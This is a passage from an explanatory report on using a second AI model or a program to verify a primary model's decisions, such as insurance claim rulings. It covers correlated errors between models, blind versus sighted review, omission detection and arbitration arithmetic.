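| Fresh session, with the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Original conversation, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

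The review in a fresh session did significantly better than a second review in the original conversation (p = 0.004), but not significantly better than a single review there (p = 0.26). On average, the fresh review found 1.4 of the five planted errors and reported 3.1 problems that did not match any of them.

The first version of the paper reported a clear advantage over all three alternatives. Song later found that in one run of the single review, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song excluded the run because there was no way to confirm that the model had produced those descriptions. The advantage over a single review would still have been significant (p = 0.043) if the run had been included.

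The remaining difference between the reviews may not come only from hiding the conversation, because the language also changed. The model reviewed the Korean work in Korean in the original conversation but in English in the fresh sessions. English may have helped the model reason, but it may also have lowered its score, because the scoring program matched keywords against Korean descriptions of the errors.

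All four reviewers saw the finished work, including any conclusions in it. The experiment therefore tests only the effect of hiding the conversation. Its modest result gives an insurer no evidence for or against a blind check, in which the reviewer would not see the conclusion.

Song also describes using fresh sessions to review the paper itself. One session found 15 errors, including figures in the abstract that did not match the tables. It did not question the references, but a later session that focused on them found invented or incorrect author names in seven of the 15 entries. A reviewer can catch an invented source only if it is instructed to look up each one and has the means to do so.

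### Why reviewers miss omissions

In Song's test, fresh-session review found 48% of the factual errors but only 19% of the important omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied this weakness in medicine, where software called an AI scribe drafts a doctor's notes from a consultation. In three earlier human audits of such notes, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors.

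Fox and colleagues paired notes containing one known error with notes that were identical except for the error. In 293 pairs, the flawed note omitted a fact from the consultation, and in another 202 it contained an added false statement or an altered detail. A reviewing model read the transcript and rated one note at a time. They measured the share of pairs in which it rated the flawed note lower, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 0.5.

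Eight versions of the review differed in whether the prompt mentioned completeness, whether the model gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. They scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. With an omission, the reviewer has no false statement to check against the transcript.

Results improved when Fox and colleagues changed the task. In their pipeline, one model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. Another removes unsupported facts and grades the rest by severity, and then a checker decides whether each fact is in the note. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is missing. A second method uses a single prompt to tell one model to list the facts and then check them. An automated search produced the prompt, and the model can see the note throughout and has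 a large allowance for reasoning.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Clean notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight ordinary reviews that gave scores | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Facts listed without seeing the note, then checked | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Facts listed and checked in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The list of facts explains only part of the improvement. On a smaller set of notes, an ordinary review scored 0.57 on omissions. Adding the pipeline's list to its prompt raised this to 0.63, and asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79. Averaging the verdicts lost much of the benefit, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. At the same false-alarm rate, the average caught 7.6% of the notes with omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

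Both methods still miss most omissions, especially when the missing fact appears elsewhere in the note, as when the examination section leaves out a finding that the summary mentions. The single prompt caught four of 57 such cases and the pipeline caught none. The pipeline also resembles the procedure that Fox and colleagues used to build the test, which could have favoured it. However, a separately written method that also checked individual facts distinguished the flawed notes about equally well, and a doctor agreed with the pipeline in all ten disagreements examined. The doctor was one of the paper's authors but did not know which system had given which verdict.

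Other ways of improving reviews may work better for errors other than omissions. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports leading results in coding, robotics and medicine from using finer scores, repeating evaluations and judging criteria separately. Fox and colleagues tried similar changes, but none made an ordinary review good enough at finding omissions to be useful.

For the burst-pipe claim, asking a reviewer "is anything missing from this memo?" is therefore a weak check. A better check would be to have a model list every departure and return in the letter before it sees the memo, then look for each one in the memo. Having the verifier solve the case afresh is even more direct, because it only has to count the days correctly and doesn't need to notice the omission.

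### Writing down expectations before seeing the work

A verifier can also state what good work should look like before reviewing it. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) call their version Self-Grounded Verification in *Let's Think in Two Steps*. They tested it mainly on AI agents that carry out tasks on websites and computers, such as buying the cheapest product of a certain kind. The verifier judges whether the agent succeeded by reviewing a record of its actions and what was on the screen.

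Verifiers tended to approve failed attempts. In one example, the agent searched for a product, put the first result in the basket and stopped. It had not compared prices or completed the purchase, but an ordinary verifier approved the attempt and wrote a justification for it. Self-Grounded Verification separates the judgement into two steps:

1. The model sees the task and the opening screen, but none of the agent's actions. It describes how someone would normally accomplish such a task. In symbols, it produces expectations *k* according to P(*k* | task, opening screen).
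2. The model receives the full record together with its own description, and judges the attempt a success, a partial success or a failure. It now produces a verdict according to P(verdict | task, full record, *k*).

In the shopping example, the verifier rejected the attempt because the price comparison was missing. The table shows results for four of the models that Andrade and colleagues tested, on about 1,300 attempts. Partial successes counted as failures.

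| Verifier | Failed attempts rejected: ordinary review | Failed attempts rejected: two steps | Successful attempts accepted: ordinary review | Successful attempts accepted: two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 65% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 78% | 90% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 87% | 86% | 85% |

In a further test on the website tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash was more accurate when it wrote its expectations before seeing the agent's actions. It judged 65% of attempts correctly in an ordinary review, and 66% when it wrote its expectations in the same response as its verdict, with the actions already in the prompt. When it wrote them beforehand, accuracy rose to 74% with nearly the same prompt and 76% with a prompt designed for the purpose. Andrade and colleagues explain that a model that has already seen the work tends to write expectations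 that fit it.

Fox and colleagues' single prompt worked even though the model could see the note while it listed the facts. But the prompt needed a large allowance for reasoning, and it was worse than the separate pipeline at rating a flawed note below the unflawed version (0.67 against 0.79). Writing the expectations before the model sees the note is not always essential, but it is a precaution that takes little effort.

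The method made every verifier in the table reject more successful attempts. Some of these rejections were reasonable, because an agent could pass under the test's scoring rules by happening to pick the cheapest product without comparing prices. Others came from expectations that were too strict. In one task, an answer from either Ohio or Pennsylvania was acceptable, but the verifier required the cheapest option across both, and an agent that had been right ran out of steps trying to meet that requirement.

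The feedback still helped overall. Agents completed 45% of the website tasks without a verifier, 46% with an ordinary one and 54% with one that used both steps. The remaining failures often came from misreading the screen, such as miscounting the objects in a picture, which better expectations cannot fix.

In this mixed design, the verifier first records how the work should be done without seeing the memo, then reviews the memo. Because the verifier has not committed to a particular answer, the memo can still influence its verdict. The insurer should store the verifier's expectations before releasing the memo and should not let the verifier revise them afterwards.

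### Choosing a method

If a case has only a few possible answers and the verifier can usually find the right one from the file, a fresh solution is the better choice. The insurer can test this on old claims with known answers by comparing two pairs of rates:

| | Fresh solution | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | Pr(answers differ \| first answer wrong) | Pr(reviewer rejects \| first answer wrong) |
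| False alarms | Pr(answers differ \| first answer right) | Pr(reviewer rejects \| first answer right) |

Suppose, as before, that each model gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong. A reviewer as accurate as GPT-4.1 was in the ordinary reviews of computer tasks would catch 64 of the primary model's errors and raise 90 false alarms. If the models' errors were uncorrelated, a blind check would catch 90 errors and also raise 90 false alarms. If both models got the same 50 claims wrong, it would catch only 50 errors, and the reviewer might do better. Shared misunderstandings would probably hurt the reviewer too, so the insurer has to measure both methods. The advantage of a blind check depends partly on choosing a second model that makes different mistakes.

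If a program or reference can test the answer directly, the insurer should use that program or reference. Software can add up a repair bill, confirm that a cited clause exists and compare a quotation with its source more reliably than a second model can.

The insurer needs both a fresh solution and a review when the reasons matter as well as the answer, for instance when the memo will become a letter to the policyholder. The verifier solves the case first. A separate session then reviews the memo and adds objections without changing the stored answer.

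If the verifier cannot solve a certain kind of case, having it review the first answer instead is unlikely to help much, since reviewers also did poorly on hard problems. Those cases should go to a person or wait for better evidence.

Tasks with many acceptable answers need a different approach, because a difference between two answers doesn't show that one is wrong. If *m* answers are equally good and each model picks one at random, the models will disagree with probability 1 − 1/*m* even though neither is wrong. With five equally suitable plumbers to recommend, they would disagree 80% of the time. Two good letters to the same policyholder would almost never match word for word.

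For such tasks, the verifier should list the requirements from the raw data before it sees the work, then check them one at a time. A letter about the burst pipe, for example, has to give the correct decision, the amount, the reason and the deadline for a complaint. The decision, amount and deadline each have one right answer, so the verifier can work them out without seeing the letter, and software can compare its answers with the letter's. The reason can be explained in many ways, so a reviewer has to read the explanation to judge whether it is accurate and clear.

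## Choosing a second model whose errors differ from the first

Suppose again that an insurer has 1,000 claims to pay or refuse, and that each of its two models gets 10% of them wrong. If the models' errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 10 claims, so a blind check exposes the other 90 of the primary model's 100 errors.

Correlated errors reduce this number. Let *p* be each model's error rate and *r* the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models always fail on the same claims. The share of claims that both get wrong is

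joint error = *p*² + *r*·*p*(1 − *p*).

If each model is wrong on a fraction *p* = 0.1 of claims and the correlation between their errors is *r* = 0.5, the probability that both are wrong on a claim is *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*) = 0.01 + 0.045 = 0.055. Out of 1,000 claims, both models are wrong on 55, so the check exposes only 45 of the primary model's 100 errors.

A sighted verifier can produce the same result without sharing any of the primary model's weaknesses. Suppose it copies the primary model's answer half the time and otherwise works out the claim itself, making errors unrelated to the primary model's. Of the 100 claims that the primary model got wrong, the verifier copies the wrong answer on 50 and makes its own mistake on 5 of the other 50, so both models are again wrong on 55 claims. The verifier also gets 45 of the remaining 900 claims wrong, so its error rate is still 10%.

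The table shows how many of the primary model's 100 errors the check exposes and how many of the 1,000 claims the models agree on.

| | Blind verifier | Verifier that copies half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 90 exposed, 820 agreements | 45 exposed, 910 agreements |
| Error correlation of 0.5 | 45 exposed, 910 agreements | 22.5 exposed, 955 agreements |

When both problems occur, the verifier copies 50 of the 100 errors and makes 27.5 of the other 50 itself, so the check exposes 22.5. In general, if the verifier copies a share *c* of the answers, the check exposes errors on a share (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*)*p*(1 − *p*) of all claims.

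An insurer that knows only that its models agree on 910 claims can't tell whether the verifier is copying the primary model or making the same mistakes on its own. The verifier may be doing neither, since two blind models with unrelated errors would also agree on about 910 claims if each got only 47 wrong. To find out, the insurer has to run the verifier on claims with known answers, both with and without the primary model's answer. Errors that the models share only when the verifier sees that answer come from copying. Blinding removes those errors, but the insurer needs a different verifier to remove the other shared errors.

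### How often models share mistakes

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for some of the best models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in 400 pairs. The models come from different companies and were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56 (interval 0.42 to 0.68). They answered separately, so copying cannot explain the correlation. If the same correlation held for the 1,000 claims, a blind check would expose about 40 of the 100 errors.

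Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven developers. The models read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli converted the correlation into an equivalent number of independent models:

*n*_eff = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been unrelated, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Differences in item difficulty explained little of this shared error, at least when Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item. However, the "correct" answer was the one that most of 100 people chose, so some of the models' errors may have been defensible readings.

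These correlations describe how often models fail on the same cases. When a question has more than two possible answers, two wrong models may still disagree and so expose the error. The share of errors that a blind check misses therefore also depends on how often the models choose the same wrong answer:

Pr(missed error) = Pr(both wrong) × Pr(same answer | both wrong).

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer, using more than 350 models in all. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the rate was about 60%, compared with one third if models chose at random among the three wrong options. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and up to ten options per question, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

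Models from different companies may make nearly the same errors. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of these. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

The chance figures are calculated as if all the wrong options were equally tempting, which they usually aren't. Two models with nothing else in common could both pick the same tempting wrong option, and the check would still miss the error. Mistakes in the answer key are a more serious problem, because when the key is wrong, two models that are both right appear to share an error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) gives an example in which the key listed B and every model answered D.

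The same pattern appears in law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

Manrique and colleagues conclude that reliability has to come from better models or better sources instead of consensus. That is a good argument against voting, but a check can catch an error when only one model disagrees. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, so an insurer that investigated every disagreement would miss few errors. It would have many disagreements to investigate, because some models were right and others wrong on two thirds of the questions. A few of the hardest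 questions depended on a document that the models had not received or on a court ruling issued after their training, and another model missing the same information would not help with those.

In forecasting, the correlation looks even higher. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error was *p* − *o*, where *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, while earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

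The models might have learned some of the outcomes in training, since the questions dated from as early as 2019. Spiro excluded questions that all three models got right with high confidence, and the correlation barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.78. But the correlation also counts bad luck as a shared error. If two forecasters sensibly give an event a 60% chance and it doesn't happen, both have an error of 0.6. The 0.77 is therefore not comparable with the correlations for right and wrong answers. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

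Models share fewer false findings when there are many ways to be wrong. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), five models searched computer logs for traces of an attack. Most false findings were each reported by only one or two of the models. When models read the same events in two log formats, only one of 75 false findings appeared in both. These results don't cover traces that all the models missed. A decision to pay or refuse, by contrast, has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree.

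### Why separate work leads to the same mistakes

In the 1980s, before language models, engineers were using pairs of separately written programs in safety systems. Knight and Leveson mention a system that controlled the wing flaps and slats of the Airbus A310 and disconnected if the two programs' results differed too much. Another system controlled railway signals around Gothenburg and turned them red if its programs disagreed. Both systems protected against a fault in one program, but not against a fault that led both programs to the same wrong result.

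In Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, 27 separately written programs failed together about ten times as often as they would have if their failures had been independent. About half of the 45 faults occurred in two or more programs. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both participating universities, so a local habit or teacher could not explain them. In one shared fault, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

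Knight and Leveson suggest two explanations. Some parts of a problem may be so difficult that different people make mistakes in the same place. Or testing may remove individual slips but leave misconceptions that many people share. Supporters of the method disputed the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had misdescribed it.

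In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers. They combined 23 models, five coding tools and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the original acceptance test. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected from their individual failure rates.

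Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake. They were supposed to find the smallest circle that encloses three points, but calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Using a different language or coding tool did not prevent this. Where both programs in a pair had failures, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 87 of the 158 pairs written with different coding tools and 34 of the 52 pairs written with the same tool.

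Combining three programs by majority vote reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of the improvement came from outvoting a single bad program that had failed 10,469 times. No combination failed more than 419 times, but voting could not remove mistakes that at least two of the three programs shared, so more than 5,000 of the 17,296 possible combinations still had some failures.

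Shared conventions can also lead models to make the same mistakes. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on six of 198 science questions and on none of 530 maths questions. Four of the six were genuine shared mistakes. In one, every model gave an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram. A second model may well follow the same convention as the first, which is another reason to give both written decision rules.

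These explanations also suggest why better models' errors might be more strongly correlated. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer, even after accounting for company and, where known, size and architecture. As models improve, they may stop making isolated mistakes but still fail on the same difficult or misleading questions.

### Whether another company's model helps

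Buying the verifier from a different company is easy and sometimes helps. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels, and found an error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company were more likely to choose the same wrong answer than two models from different companies, by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm.

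Other results show no benefit from choosing a model from a different company. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. In *ClinEdge* (2026), a test of difficult medical cases, most of the seven systems chose the same wrong option on nine of 11 multiple-choice cases. *ClinEdge* concludes that "asking a second vendor is not really a second opinion", but its cases are unusual, so it does not show how often systems share errors in routine work.

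Changing the prompt is an even weaker way to get a different opinion. Hossain and colleagues expected errors to be more similar among models using the same style of prompt, but found no difference on their main dataset. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) likewise reports that a new prompt or programming language had little effect. All twelve models benefited more from being combined with other models than with copies of themselves, but voting still achieved less than half the improvement that independent failures would have given. Using the primary model as the verifier and telling it to "be sceptical" is therefore unlikely to produce very different mistakes.

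*When Does Verification Pay Off?* compares models that reviewed their own solutions, those of other models in the same family and those from other families. It covers 37 models and nine sets of problems, and measures the benefit of a review as

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy,

where precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct. This is the improvement to expect if the solver keeps trying until the reviewer accepts a solution. If a solver is right 70% of the time and 80% of the accepted solutions are correct, the gain is 10 percentage points.

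The gain from review was smallest when models reviewed their own solutions and largest when they reviewed solutions from another model family. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Self-review may have helped little because some models already check their work as they write. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions.

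Reviewers were also more likely to accept a wrong solution if it resembled the ones they would have written. They could see the solution they were checking, so familiar reasoning may have persuaded a reviewer that would not have made the same mistake alone. The result is a good reason not to let a model review its own memo, but it does not show how strongly errors would correlate in a blind check. The models tested were all open, with no more than 72 billion parameters.

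Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to predict shared mistakes from ordinary writing. They collected 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how well one model's text helped to compress another's:

NCD(*x*, *y*) = (*C*(*xy*) − min{*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)}) / max{*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)}.

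Here *C*(*x*) is the length of text *x* after compression, and *xy* is texts *x* and *y* joined together. If the two texts share many sequences, the joined text compresses well and the distance is small. Tieman and Markou then shuffled the texts to estimate how much of the distance came only from character frequencies, and removed that part.

Models that were further apart on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten separate sets of questions. The rank correlation was −0.216 (interval −0.309 to −0.122), after accounting for the models' accuracy and the similarity in meaning of their responses. Similarity in meaning did not clearly predict shared mistakes after accounting for accuracy. The result for reviewers was different, perhaps because the researchers had measured the similarity of the same solutions that the reviewers judged.

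A correlation of −0.216 is too weak a basis for choosing a verifier. Tieman and Markou also did not test whether picking a distant model makes a system more reliable. Their measure could help an insurer draw up a shortlist of models when it has no claims with known answers, but comparing the candidates' mistakes on real claims would give much better evidence.

### A second opinion or a better reviewer

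Song also tested whether a review by another model finds more errors than a second review by the same model. The test used the same 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Across 900 sessions, Song compared reviews by Claude with reviews by GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In the main comparison, all the reviewers saw only the finished work. A scoring program matched their comments to the planted errors.

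| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude in two fresh sessions | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude in a fresh session and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

The first Claude review found 56 errors. A second Claude review found eight more, while a GPT-5.4 review found 29 more, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.006). But GPT-5.4 found 64 errors on its own, as many as the two Claude reviews together, so the improvement may have come from adding a better reviewer, whether or not its errors differed from Claude's.

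Song therefore also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews, leaving out one piece of work because a session had failed. The mixed pair found 82 of the remaining 145 errors, and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The difference of 4.1 percentage points is not significant (interval −2.1 to 10.3). The experiment does not show how much of the advantage came from using a different model and how much from using a more capable one.

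Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. If they had found errors independently, they would have had about 24 in common (56 × 64/150). Some planted errors were probably easier for any model to find. The result also depends on the particular sessions, as Claude found 56 errors in its first round of reviews but only 37 and 29 in the other two. Nobody checked the scoring program's matches by hand.

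Using a different model as the reviewer did not help when that model was weak. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no better than Claude did when reviewing its own work in a fresh session. The best reviewer also depended on the kind of work. Claude had a higher F1 score than GPT-5.4 on code but a lower one on tutorials.

A different model can also raise objections that come from gaps in its own knowledge. Song's program attributed 187 of 1,995 false alarms by the outside reviewers to such gaps. In 136 of these, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool did not exist. An insurer's verifier could make the same kind of error if it lacked information about a recent change in the law, and the obvious remedy would be to supply the current rules.

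All of these reviewers saw the work they were checking. The experiment supports using a capable outside model for review but does not measure how often two models reach the same wrong answer when each solves a case from the raw data.

### Difference and competence

Low error correlation is useful only if the verifier is also competent. A verifier that answered at random would make errors unrelated to the primary model's. On pay-or-refuse claims, it would flag half of the primary model's errors, but also half of its correct answers.

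Hossain and colleagues' results show the trade-off in real models. Between a leading model and an open one, the average error correlation was only 0.07, but the open models were right just 66% of the time. When two models have different error rates *p* and *q*, the formula becomes

joint error = *pq* + *r*√[*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)].

The table applies it to 1,000 claims, using Hossain and colleagues' average figures. The primary model, a leading one, gets 80 claims wrong.

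| | Leading model as verifier | Open model as verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's errors | 80 | 340 |
| Error correlation with the primary model | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Claims that both get wrong | 48 | 36 |
| Primary model's errors exposed | 32 | 44 |
| Correct first answers that the verifier disputes | 32 | 304 |

The open model catches 12 more errors but also disagrees with 272 more correct answers, so someone would have to settle more than 20 extra disagreements for each extra error found. That could be worthwhile if a wrong refusal left a family without a home, but not if the dispute were over a broken window. The result also holds only if whoever settles the disagreements recognises the correct answer, which becomes harder when the verifier is wrong in most of them.

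A high correlation can also make two good models look worse than they are. The open models' errors correlate at only 0.20, but their error rates are 34%, so two of them would both be wrong on about 160 claims. Two leading models have a correlation of 0.56 but would both be wrong on only 48. The insurer should compare pairs of models by how many errors remain hidden and how many false alarms they produce, because the correlation alone shows neither.

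A verifier's accuracy also limits how many errors it can share with the primary model, whereas being different from that model does not guarantee a limit. If the verifier gets only 20 of 1,000 claims wrong and the primary model gets 100 wrong, they can share at most 20 errors. The verifier would therefore expose at least 80 of the primary model's errors, however correlated the two models' errors are. Similarly, 27 of Ron and colleagues' 48 programs never failed in a million tests, so comparing a faulty program with any of those 27 would have exposed every failure.

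If the second model is better than the first, the insurer could use it as the primary model instead. Cost is one reason not to, since a cheaper model could handle every claim first and the expensive one could check only the refusals and the largest payments. If the insurer can afford to run both on every claim, it makes sense to have the better one answer first and to choose the other for how many of the better one's errors it catches.

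Among candidates of similar accuracy, the insurer should pick the model whose mistakes differ most from the first model's, even if both come from the same family. In the fact-checking study, a second stage that made very different errors from the judge it replaced improved accuracy by 10.0 percentage points, while the stage with the most similar errors improved it by 3.0. The useful difference came from pairing a model that often withheld a verdict with one that usually gave one. The study compared only six arrangements, so this is a suggestion to test on real claims rather than a general rule.

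### Verifiers that are not language models

A verifier can be an ordinary program instead of another language model. For the burst-pipe claim, a short program could use the dates the family left and returned to calculate their longest absence, without miscounting days, and compare it with the policy's 30-day limit.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested language models on eligibility rules with exceptions, and some failed repeatedly on the same case. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly found a 59-year-old veteran ineligible in all three attempts. GPT-5-mini was right once in three attempts, and GPT-5.4 was right every time. If one Claude model had checked the other, even repeatedly, it would have confirmed the mistake. The models did well on many other cases, and the leading models got all 43 cases about a language requirement right.

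The paper proposes turning the rules into a program once and running it on each case. The program always gives the same answer for the same facts, while several of the language models' results changed within six weeks even though the prompt and test software stayed the same. Such changes also matter when the verifier is a language model, because an update to either model could change which errors they share.

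A program still depends on someone having written the rules correctly. If a programmer entered 60 days instead of 30, the program would apply the wrong limit to every claim. But other people can read the rule, and a single correction fixes it everywhere.

The program also needs the right dates. Given a departure on 20 January, it returns 25 days, but given the primary model's date of 2 January, it returns 43 and appears to confirm the refusal. The insurer should therefore have the blind verifier, or a person, extract the dates from the letter. This second reading checks the dates, and the program removes counting errors.

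A person can handle claims that are hard to turn into rules, and may notice things that language models tend to miss. But people can also make the same mistakes as models, since models learn from human writing. Spiro compared the models' average bias with that of human forecasters in five subject areas. For questions resolved before ChatGPT appeared, the two patterns were similar (a correlation of 0.87), though five areas are too few for a firm conclusion. A claims handler might also assume, as a model might, that the first date in a letter is the one that matters.

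The insurer can also look for evidence from a different source. If the house had a water meter that recorded daily use, the readings would probably show that someone was there between 9 and 20 January. Unlike rereading the letter, checking the meter could reveal the mistake even if the letter gave the wrong dates.

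## Comparing the two answers and settling disagreements

Once both models have answered, the insurer has to decide whether the answers match and what to do if they don't. It should store both answers and have software compare them, using a rule written in advance, before anyone sees them. Without a rule, a claims handler who has seen the answers can dismiss an inconvenient difference as a matter of wording.

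The insurer should also decide in advance how many times each model answers. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) had seven models each extract data from 18 articles five times. On average, 19.2% of the values were right in some runs and wrong in others, so the researchers recommend running a model at least five times and taking the majority answer.

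Running the verifier again only when it disagrees would weaken the check. Suppose the primary model gets a claim wrong and the verifier would make the same mistake in one run out of ten. If the insurer reruns the verifier once after a disagreement and accepts any match, the chance of missing the error rises from 10% to 19%.

### Rules for deciding whether two answers match

For a yes-or-no question, the answers match only if both are yes or both are no. Two answers of "unable to decide" do not count as a match, because the claim still needs a decision.

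Numbers need a tolerance, since two estimates of a repair bill will rarely agree to the penny. Radiotherapy departments have the same problem when a second program recalculates a planned radiation dose. Jolly, Dunn and Kenny (2016), in *A clinical database to assess action levels and tolerances*, collected 1,000 such checks and set two limits from the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the results:

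- action level: μ ± 2σ
- tolerance: μ ± 3σ

If the differences between the two models' estimates follow a normal distribution, about 5% of ordinary differences fall more than two standard deviations from the mean, and 0.3% fall more than three. Suppose that on past claims with known answers, the verifier's estimates averaged 1% above the primary model's, and the differences had a standard deviation of 3%. A claims handler would then look at any difference outside −5% to +7%, and the insurer would hold the payment if the difference was outside −8% to +10%.

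One tolerance may not suit every kind of claim. *Generation, validation, and benchmarking of a commercial independent Monte Carlo calculation* describes professional guidance for radiotherapy in which the limits depend on the clinical situation, such as whether the dose is high or low. Two answers that lead to different decisions must also count as a disagreement, however close they are. Counts of 29 and 31 days are close, but only 31 exceeds the policy's 30-day limit.

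Before software can compare two written recommendations, each has to be split into separate claims. For the burst pipe, the claims would include the decision, the amount, the dates of each absence and the policy clause. Each claim then gets one of three results: the answers agree, they conflict, or one of them is incomplete.

Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, used similar categories when GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro separately extracted 48 facts from each of eight studies of knee surgery. Under their written rules, an answer was partly correct if, for example, it gave an average but left out the range. Both models were fully correct on 315 of the 384 facts, partly correct on 28 and wrong on 15. Comparing the answers could miss problems in many of those last 43 facts, because the models often left out the same details.

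Numbers should be compared together with what they describe. "£4,000 for the kitchen floor" in one answer does not match "£4,000 for the whole repair" in the other. Romanov and colleagues' models found the right measurement at least 99% of the time, but identified the biological preparation it belonged to only 80.7% of the time.

If a model has to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, it should see them without labels, and any doubt should count as a disagreement.

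### How many errors arbitration leaves

Arbitration only reaches the claims on which the models disagree. Let *J* be the number of claims that both models get wrong, *D* the number of disagreements and *a* the share of disagreements that the arbiter decides correctly. With only two possible answers,

final errors = *J* + (1 − *a*)*D*.

The table uses the same 1,000 claims as before, with each model wrong on 100 and an arbiter who is right 90% of the time.

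| | Unrelated errors | Error correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Primary model's errors before the check | 100 | 100 |
| Claims that both models get wrong | 10 | 55 |
| Disagreements | 180 | 90 |
| Disagreements decided wrongly | 18 | 9 |
| Final errors | 28 | 64 |

With correlated errors, even a perfect arbiter would leave 55 mistakes. A verifier that makes different mistakes from the first model would help the insurer more than a better arbiter would.

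A weak verifier can also waste reviewers' time, because most disagreements come from its own errors. Suppose the primary model is wrong on 2% of 1,000 claims and the verifier on 20%, with unrelated errors. The primary model then makes 20 mistakes, and the verifier repeats four of them. The models disagree on 212 claims, and the primary model is right on 196 of these. If a claims handler spends ten minutes on each disagreement, the insurer pays for about 35 hours of work to find 16 errors.

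It may not even come out ahead. An arbiter who is right 90% of the time decides about 21 of the 212 disagreements wrongly. With the four shared mistakes, that makes 25 final errors, compared with 20 if the insurer had never checked. For arbitration to help, the arbiter has to satisfy

*a* > 1 − *s*,

where *s* is the share of disagreements in which the primary model is wrong. Here *s* is 16/212, so the arbiter must be right more than 92.5% of the time. This assumes the arbiter is equally accurate whichever model is right.

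Large projects produce more disagreements than people can settle. In *ReFormBench* (2026), two models made 150,000 pass-or-fail judgements and disagreed on 18,492 of them. People settled only a sample of these. At ten minutes each, settling all of them would have taken about 3,100 hours.

### Two systems that act on disagreement

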